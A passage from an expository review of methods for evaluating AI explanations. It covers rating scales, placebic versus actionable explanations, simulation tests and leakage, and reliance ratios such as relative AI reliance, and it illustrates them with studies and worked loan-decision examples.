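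People do separate some of these constructs under other conditions. In Schuff and colleagues' experiment with restaurant reviews, each participant saw only one version of the system and rated it on several published scales. Perceived predictability and trust correlated at 0.56. The usual correction for measurement error, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' alphas, raises this to 0.68, still far from 0.97. Heatmaps also led to higher ratings of predictability but lower ratings of trust than bar charts did, whereas a halo effect would have moved both ratings in the same direction.

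Constructs closer to understanding are harder to tell apart. Schuff and colleagues also gave participants an older scale that covers transparency, understandability and predictability. It correlated with their own scale at 0.86, or 0.99 after the same correction. They defend having a separate scale partly because it had some relation to how well people predicted what the system would do, while the older one had none.

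It seems, then, that trust ratings can differ from ratings of perceived understanding if the study allows it, while ratings of satisfaction, clarity and perceived understanding may all measure the same impression. The six results favoring written explanations should count as about two: people preferred them and found they took less effort. Naveed and colleagues call the differences between their constructs provisional.

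The researchers also did not measure whether the preferred written explanations were faithful. They had prompted the language model for a convincing and trustworthy text based on the cues that shoppers use to spot fake reviews.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People might rate an explanation highly because it reads well, even if it explains nothing. Researchers test this with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain no information about the model's reasons. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a stranger asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. People agreed more often if the stranger gave a reason, even an empty one such as having to make copies, but the empty reason helped only when the favour was small.

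Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2019, with a prototype app that recommended healthy food. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that placebic explanations raised trust and perceived understanding about as much as real ones did, but Eiband's study was small. Later results were mixed. Bingjie Liu, for example, found that placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought a human, rather than a machine, had provided them.

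Shymanski and colleagues used chess puzzles to compare placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain something the reader can use in later decisions. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended moves, then solved up to five on their own. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which adds nothing to the recommendation. The third got actionable ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which names a tactic they could look for again. The score for each puzzle was 1 divided by the square root of the product of moves and seconds, so two moves in 30 seconds earned 0.129. After the researchers removed unfinished, very slow and error-ridden attempts, 102 people remained in the practice section and 70 in the test.

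In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski et al. repeated the comparison with a less familiar task. They asked 189 people, in three groups of 63, to choose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. One placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would pay the person most in the long run. The actionable version added that the person had a long life ahead and so should wait for the larger payments. Everyone practised on ten cases, then took a test of ten more without help.

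| Average result in the test | No explanations | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Error in claiming age, in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people who received actionable explanations did significantly better in the test than those who received placebic ones. Their advantage over people with no explanations was not significant in chess. In the pension task, it was significant for the bonus participants earned but not for the size of their errors.

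Both questionnaires had nine statements, three each about satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the AI assistant, and how much its explanations had helped. None of the ratings differed significantly between the placebic and actionable groups in either experiment. This may be because people cannot tell an empty explanation from a useful one, or because there were too few participants to detect a difference. In chess, only 32 people with placebic explanations and 35 with actionable ones answered the questionnaire.

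The pension study also tested whether the groups' ratings were similar enough to rule out a difference of more than half a point on the seven-point scale. Only satisfaction with the assistant passed, and only just (p = 0.048, where the limit is 0.05). Two of its three statements were about enjoying the assistant and the collaboration, which probably depends little on the quality of an explanation. On the statements about how much the explanations had helped, the actionable group's ratings were 0.3 standard deviations higher. A study of this size would miss a true difference that large more often than not, so people may well have noticed a difference between the explanations.

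The researchers had also expected even placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but both times they found no significant difference. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people in the chess study, because the rest of the screen blurred for a moment whenever one appeared.

The two experiments are better evidence against relying on ratings than for the idea that people will like any explanation. If Shymanski and colleagues had used only questionnaires, they would have found no significant difference between explanations that taught people something and explanations that didn't. The experiments are also more about teaching than about explainable AI in the usual sense, since researchers wrote the explanations by hand and tested whether people had learned a task.

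### When an AI writes the explanation

The placebic comparison matters more when the explanation is fluent text from a language model. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and heatmaps from seven situations, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone rated all seven twice, once with only the image and a brief description, and once with a text about the image written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the participants saw the texts in the first round and half in the second.

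Participants gave one rating from 1 to 5 for each construct. The average rating for "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it. Trust in the model's prediction rose by 0.26 points, to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose in all seven situations, and people who seldom used explainability tools gained most. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, also found gains, of 0.43 in perceived understanding and 0.30 in trust, so the effect on ratings is fairly well established.

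Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the models better, noticed more of their errors or relied on them more sensibly, and they recommend such tests for future work. They also did not include a third group given placebic texts, equally long and fluent but with no information about the chart. Such a group would have shown how much of the gain came from the content.

Some details give reason to doubt that all of it did. The researchers instructed the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where figures were available. The text about circuit boards therefore mentions that such heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, which is a good reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works. That text runs to nearly 200 words, and half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on the page, including the time to enter their ratings,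 so few of them can have read it all. Yet the circuit boards produced the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points. In the earlier run, people spent about twice as long on pages with text, so haste cannot fully explain the results.

Truss and colleagues also calculate that perceived understanding mediated nearly all of the increase in trust (0.24 points). This fits the idea that people trust a model more because they understand it better, but it fits a halo effect just as well. The same person gave both ratings about the same page, and the fake-review study showed that such ratings can move together whatever they are meant to measure.

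### What ratings are good for

Self-report is still useful because some constructs are feelings, such as whether Maria thinks the bank treated her fairly. The only practical way to learn about a feeling is to ask. Her satisfaction also matters because a customer who finds the refusal letter baffling or insulting may complain or take her business elsewhere, even if every number in it is correct. Similarly, a loan officer who finds the explanations tiresome will stop opening them, so they can't improve his decisions. Asking him whether he would keep using the system gives an early warning, which the bank can later check against how often he uses it.

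Ratings can also reveal a problem that performance tests miss. Schuff and colleagues cite research on computer interfaces in which people preferred the slower of two designs. They also cite a study of university teaching by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues. Students in active classes, where they worked on problems themselves, learned more than students who listened to lectures, but felt that they had learned less. They took the extra effort as a sign of failure. A test of knowledge would have shown only that the active classes worked. Because the researchers also asked students how much they felt they had learned, they found out why students might resist active classes and could suggest ways to prepare students for them.

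## Testing whether people can predict the model

A bank can test whether a loan officer understands its model by showing him an application he has never seen and asking him to predict the model's decision. About a quarter of the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed tested people's actual understanding in a similar way, most often with financial tasks.

### What the tests ask

In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the model's output. The officer might see an applicant who earns £28,000, wants to borrow £8,000 and is otherwise typical. The model estimates this applicant's risk at 16 per cent, below the bank's limit of 20 per cent, so the right answer is "approve". In an easier variant, relative simulation, participants pick which of several applicants will get the highest risk estimate.

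In counterfactual simulation, participants know the model's output for one case and predict its output for a changed version of that case. The officer sees Maria's application, the refusal and an explanation of it, and predicts what the model's output would have been if Maria had asked for £8,000. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants instead find a change that would reverse the refusal, such as raising Maria's income to £35,000.

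Comprehension questions test narrower knowledge. The officer might be asked whether the model uses an applicant's postcode, whether a larger loan raises or lowers the estimate, or whether the model got a particular case wrong. Rong and colleagues cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who pointed out that simulation is a reasonable test only if the model is simple enough for a person to grasp. If a model has hundreds of features, people may be able to answer only the narrower questions.

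The right answer in a simulation test is always the model's output, so if the model approves an applicant who later defaults, "approve" is still correct. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a model that identifies birds, reports both how often participants picked the same species as the model and how often they picked the true one. A keen birdwatcher would often pick the true species, and would therefore often match the model when it was right, without having learned anything about the model.

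### Practice, guesses and leaked answers

Suppose the bank has 200 trainees predict the model's decisions on 20 applications, and they get 60 per cent right on average. Half of them then study a set of past decisions with explanations, predict 20 new decisions and get 75 per cent right. The explanations seem to have added 15 points. But the other trainees study the same past decisions without explanations, and they improve to 68 per cent, because they have had practice and have seen more of what the model does. The explanations therefore added:

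(75 − 60) − (68 − 60) = 7 points

How impressive 7 points is depends on how much room there was to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the trainees, the normalised gain is 0.07/0.32, or about 0.22, so the explanations reduced errors by about 22 per cent. If the group without explanations had reached 93 per cent, the same 7-point improvement would have produced a perfect score and a normalised gain of 1.

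People can also score well without understanding the model. If the bank's model approves 80 per cent of applicants, a trainee who always answers "approve" gets 80 per cent right. A trainee who knows a lot about lending can judge each applicant himself and match the model whenever it is correct. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented both by choosing test cases in which the model gave each answer equally often and was wrong half the time. Someone who always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent, and so would someone who knew the correct answer in every case.

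A test can also fail because the explanation contains the answer, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the trainees predict each decision while reading the bank's letter. Every refusal letter begins "We declined your application", so they score close to 100 per cent, and would do so even if the reasons that followed were irrelevant. When they next see an application without a letter, they predict no better than before. Numbers can also reveal the answer. If a display shows the typical applicant's 12 per cent along with Maria's weights of 7 and 5, a trainee only has to add them up to get 24 and compare that with the limit.

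Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation is vulnerable to this problem because people see an input together with its explanation. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same cases the explanations described. In their own forward tests, they explained one set of cases and tested people on another. In their counterfactual tests, they gave people an explanation for the original input and asked them to predict the output for an edited version. They chose the edits so that the output changed half the time, since otherwise people could do well by repeating the original answer.

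They also made participants answer every question. If people can skip questions, an explanation that applies to very few cases can look excellent, because people answer only those cases.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) deals with leakage in the scoring instead. A second model, which stands in for a person, tries to predict the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation is classed as leaking. Researchers then measure how much the explanations improve prediction in the leaking and non-leaking groups, and give the two results equal weight. Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak, and that accuracy rises by 30 points with those and falls by 5 with the other 20. The ordinary average is a gain of 23 points, but the adjusted one is 12.5. The paper does not treat leakage as a fault in the explanation itself. "You have missed six payments this year" makes a refusal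 easy to guess, but it may still be the true reason.

### Apartments, aliens and film reviews

Three studies from 2018 to 2020 shaped how researchers use these tests. The earliest, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its multipliers as well. The four versions made identical predictions for every apartment but one, so nearly any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

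The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each version and another 250 without a model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. If someone guessed $1 million and the model predicted $1.2 million, the simulation error was $200,000.

People who saw the multipliers of the two-feature model had the smallest simulation errors, as the researchers had expected, but those who saw all eight multipliers had the largest. Showing people how the model works therefore helped them predict it when there were two multipliers, but not when there were eight.

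The people who best predicted the model's outputs did not use the model any better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model, which added $350,000 per bathroom, gave it an implausibly high price. People who could see the multipliers corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices closer to the US average, produced the same pattern.

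Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the multipliers had distracted people from the odd layout, and their later experiments support this. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its multipliers corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the multipliers.

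In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which features of a rule-based explanation make it hard to use. They invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The explanation was a list of rules linking conditions, such as the weather or the alien's mood, to types of food or drug. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or say whether changing one condition would alter that. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stop for long breaks.

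The experiments varied the length of the list from two lines to ten, the number of newly defined concepts from one to five, and how often the same condition recurred. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra concept added about six. Repetition made little difference. Defining a concept once and then referring to it by name slowed people down by 8 to 13 seconds compared with writing the conditions out each time. Questions about a changed condition were the hardest. People got more of them wrong than simulation questions and, in five of the six experiments, took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them.

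The complexity of the rules had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. Because the rules stayed on the screen throughout and described the invented system completely, the experiments measured how easily people could read and apply an explanation. They did not test whether people had learned anything they could use without the explanation, or whether a simplified explanation would help them predict a more complicated model.

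Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output, using real models and software-generated explanations. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions.

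The study tested five kinds of explanation. LIME gives each feature a weight by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that ends in a different output. The composite method combines all four. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two columns divide the answers by subject, and the last two divide the same answers by type of test.

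| Explanation | Income | Film reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +11.3* | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results with asterisks were statistically significant. With twenty comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The margins of error were around 10 points either way, so the study could not have detected a modest benefit such as the 7 points in the trainee example.

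Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but they had no comparison group that studied the examples twice without explanations. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice. The effect of practice was probably small, since several of the changes were close to zero or negative.

A true explanation may not help people predict the model, as one failure shows. The model judged a review that began "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and the Anchor rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" are positive. In the edited review, "bittersweet" had become "teary" and two other words had changed. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help people predict that the model would now judge the review negative. Across the various explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

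Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite was among the highest rated, although it did not clearly improve people's predictions. Higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions. For film reviews, one extra point on the scale went with accuracy anywhere from 2.9 percentage points lower to 5.2 higher, so a weak relationship is still possible.

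### Why averages and single formats mislead

Other researchers had compared weights with rules and reached conflicting results. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) offer a likely reason. They had 340 people complete 27,600 trials with models that graded wines or classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Weights helped most with wine, where the chemical measurements affected the result in a fairly steady way, while rules helped most with mushrooms, where the relationships were less regular. Researchers who used only one of these data sets could therefore have found either format better, depending on which they chose.

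People also predicted the model much less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, but not when they had to recall the weights. A bank that wants officers to remember how its model works should therefore remove the explanation before testing them. People found counterfactual tasks harder than forward ones, as in Lage and colleagues' experiments. In this study, the counterfactual tasks were harder because people had to reason backwards from the output they wanted to an edit that would produce it.

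Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to find out how faithful an explanation has to be. They invented a classifier that sorted line charts into two classes by the pattern in one part of the chart, so they knew which part mattered. A highlight showed people where to look, and the researchers set it to cover 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of that part. Each of 200 people saw one version, practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

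Accuracy was lower at 70 per cent than at 100, but no lower at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Small differences in a computed faithfulness score may therefore not affect users, though this result comes from one artificial task.

Even with perfect highlights, only some people predicted well above chance. Less faithful highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse. An average can hide this. If a third of a bank's officers predict 95 per cent of decisions correctly and the rest guess and get half right, the average is 65 per cent, although neither group scores that.

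Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. They may have found a different cue that happened to give the same answers on those charts. An officer could likewise base his predictions on the fact that the model refuses most applicants from one town, when the model actually uses their incomes. He would predict well until a rich applicant from that town applied. A simulation test can catch such a mistake only if it includes cases where the two cues lead to different predictions, so it is sensible to have people describe the rule as well.

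### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, but those explanations may not describe how they reached the answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with counterfactual simulation. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, regardless of whether they really can.

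In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when the researchers asked, it answered no. Its first explanation was factually sound but misled readers about how it would answer a related question.

Chen and colleagues computed two scores, precision and generality. Precision is the share of follow-up questions on which the model answers as people expect from its explanation. Generality is the variety of questions that the explanation covers, calculated as 1 minus the average similarity between them. For example, an explanation about all birds covers a wider variety of questions than an explanation about eagles. On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, average precision was about 80 per cent. As a check, the researchers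 made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so people can use precision to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Different people's ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4, but the correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.02. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make it any more predictable.

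Predicting the exact wording of a longer text is practically impossible, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into separate claims. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explained that a news summary should include the key event and any quotations, people checked whether its summaries of other articles did so. Between 81 and 89 per cent of the expected items appeared in the news summaries, but only 51 to 59 per cent appeared in medical advice. The medical result is less certain because GPT-4 Turbo also did the splitting, and it split only 57 per cent of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96 per cent for news.

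Precision has no baseline for how well people predict without an explanation. A reader who knows only that a model said eagles can fly might still guess its answer about penguins, so 80 per cent precision may be little better than such guesses. To measure this baseline, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first from its original answer alone and then with its explanation as well.

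Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance or the benefit of a second look. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people predict the model, but the more striking result is that people became much surer of predictions that had hardly improved. Some participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question.

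Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations improved the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess and unanswered questions probably counted as errors. On one type of question, the weaker model got only 40.5 per cent right without explanations, when random guessing would get half right. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. Since each question had two possible answers, this is poor evidence that a language model can stand in for people. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on the narrower task of judging what an explanation logically implies.

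The largest of these tests used no human participants. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of real or realistic cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a case that differed in one or two details, both with and without seeing the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them. The normalised gain was between 11 and 37 per cent.

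Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained information about the model that an outsider would lack. They replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell slightly, with the largest drop in the GPT-5 family, from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. They present the drop as evidence that models do have such information about themselves, and they are probably right, since it appeared in all five families they tested. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model. Most of the benefit seems to come from stating a sensible reason for the answer, which other models are likely to share.

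These results suggest that a language model's explanations help other language models predict its answers, at least on structured yes-or-no cases. It is still unclear whether they help people do the same, because only one of these experiments compared human predictions with and without explanations, and it was small and used an old model.

### Does anyone need to predict the model?

A loan officer can see the model's output on his screen, so his job is to decide whether to accept it rather than to predict it. Experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show that people can get better at predicting a model without getting better at deciding whether to accept its output. A bank that relies on a simulation test can therefore misjudge how well its officers will decide. A failure question, such as whether the model is wrong about this applicant, comes closer to the officer's job.

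Other people do need to know what a system will do with cases they have not seen. Chen and colleagues argue that an accurate mental model tells people where a system can be used safely and whether it is biased against some group. Limpijankit and colleagues point to medicine, where failing to anticipate a system's behaviour can be dangerous. For instance, the operator of a hospital alarm has to know which patients it is likely to miss, so that a nurse can check on them.

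The case is weaker for auditors who have access to the model. An auditor with access to the model at Maria's bank can enter Maria's application with a different income and see the result without an explanation. But she cannot try every combination of details for every applicant, so she has to know which ones are worth trying. An auditor without access, such as a journalist or a consumer group with a collection of refusal letters, depends on explanations much more.

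For these users, the choice of test questions matters as much as the score. In Hong and Roth's study, people without explanations predicted 82 per cent of answers when the follow-up only swapped a word, such as "all" for "some", and 36 per cent when it changed an assumption behind the question. Chen and colleagues advise users and developers to choose the questions that matter for their application. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would want pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

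Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped predictors on average for all 18 models. But for the ten models they report in detail, between 6 and 15 per cent of the explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one of their cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would continue again.

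## Measuring people's decisions and their reliance on the AI

Some researchers judge an explanation only by whether people make better decisions with it than without it, because people can predict a model's outputs well and still make bad decisions.

### Better than either alone

The basic measure is team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's advice. Suppose officers get 65 per cent of decisions right alone and 75 per cent with the model. The model has clearly helped them. But if the model gets 80 per cent right by itself, the bank would make fewer mistakes without the officers. Researchers therefore compare the team with its better member:

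gain = team accuracy − the higher of the person's accuracy and the AI's accuracy

For this bank the gain is 75 − 80, or minus 5 points. When the gain is positive, researchers speak of complementary performance.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations raised people's accuracy, but none showed complementary performance. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, even a bad explanation will look helpful if it makes them follow the AI more often.

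Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI did about as well as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88 per cent. On the other two tasks, people helped by the AI were also more accurate than either people or the AI alone, and explanations again did not significantly improve accuracy.

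On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, the explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves. The researchers also tried giving reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people follow doubtful advice less often but did not significantly improve their decisions.

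### Who changed their mind, and were they right?

To find out how advice affects a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. They usually have people answer alone, then see the advice and answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which mainly used this procedure.

The two answers make it possible to calculate the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It measures how readily people follow the AI, but not whether they should have. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that separate good switches from bad ones:

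relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and the ideal is 1 on both. They leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The ratios are still in use, for instance in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which applies them to people who get advice from several AIs at once.

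Imagine that Maria's bank takes 100 past loans and has its officers say whether each borrower repaid.

| | Officers right at first | Officers wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 52 | 28 |
| AI wrong | 13 | 7 |

Working alone, the officers get 65 cases right and the AI gets 80. They disagree on 41 cases. The bank then tries two explanations, and the officers keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

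| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 25 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 3 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Switch fraction | 35 of 41 (0.85) | 24 of 41 (0.59) |
| Right final decisions | 52 + 25 + 3 = 80 | 52 + 20 + 9 = 81 |

With explanation A, officers defer to the AI in nearly every disagreement, including ten in which they had been right. They catch three of the AI's mistakes and reject three good recommendations. With explanation B, they catch nine mistakes but reject eight good recommendations. The gain over the AI is the number of mistakes caught minus the number of good recommendations rejected, which is 3 − 3 = 0 for A and 9 − 8 = 1 for B. The total number of correct decisions therefore differs by only one in a hundred.

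*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which the AI is right 70 per cent of the time. One explanation could raise people's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent by making them follow the AI less often but more selectively. Another could produce the same rise by making them follow it 90 per cent of the time.

If the model could get worse, the bank should care how its officers reach 80 per cent. Suppose that after a recession the AI also gets wrong 13 of the 52 loans that both used to get right, so that its accuracy falls to 67 per cent. If the officers' two ratios stay the same, they will get 39 + 25 + 6 = 70 right with explanation A and 39 + 20 + 18 = 77 with B. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have got it wrong anyway.

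The ratios also show whether officers can tell good advice from bad. If they could not, they would switch equally often in both situations, and the two ratios would add up to 1. The sum is 1.12 for explanation A and 1.41 for explanation B.

This check changes how to interpret the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the ratios. They had 200 people judge 16 hotel reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them, and highlighted influential words for one group. Relative AI reliance was 30 per cent without the highlights and 39 per cent with them, a difference at the edge of significance. Relative self-reliance was 72 per cent without them and 69 per cent with them, not a reliable difference. People without highlights mostly kept their first answers, switching to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time and to right advice 30 per cent of the time, although the researchers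 took the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. People with highlights switched to wrong advice 31 per cent of the time and to right advice 39 per cent of the time, so the explanations may have helped them tell right advice from wrong a little better.

Other explanations have improved one ratio but worsened the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

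### The same name for different sums

Researchers calculate over-reliance in at least two ways. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies took what they call the traditional view, in which people over-rely whenever they end up agreeing with wrong advice. With explanation B, the officers do so in 11 of the 20 cases in which the AI is wrong, or 55 per cent. Another ten studies took Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves out the seven cases in which the officers had already made the same mistake themselves. The rate for the same decisions is then 4 of 13, or 31 per cent. Two studies took a third view, in which a switch from a wrong answer to right advice is "beneficial over-reliance". Schemmer and colleagues call the same switch correct AI reliance.

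Some papers also use a new name for an old measure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) defines "appropriate reliance" as accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, which amounts to team accuracy. Explanations raised it by 2.1 points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave the advice in parts. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

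A further difficulty is that the two ratios require a first answer, which people often don't give in real work. A loan officer usually sees the model's score as soon as he opens the file. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it, so the procedure can alter the behaviour that it is meant to measure. They show that for yes-or-no decisions researchers can learn a good deal without it:

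mistakes caught = (team accuracy − AI accuracy + share of advice overridden) / 2

With explanation B, the officers override 17 per cent of the advice, so they catch (81 − 80 + 17)/2 = 9 mistakes per hundred decisions, as in the table. This method cannot show whether someone who followed bad advice would have decided wrongly without it.

### A chatbot that explains loan decisions

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether people rely on an AI more sensibly if they can talk to it about its reasons. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications each, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP weights and counterfactuals. A third got the same explanations from a chatbot with fixed menus. For a fourth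 group, the chatbot also compared the model's reasons with the ones the participant had given. The fifth could type any question to a chatbot running on GPT-4.

| Average result | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Comparing chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Switch fraction | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
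| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Minutes taken | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

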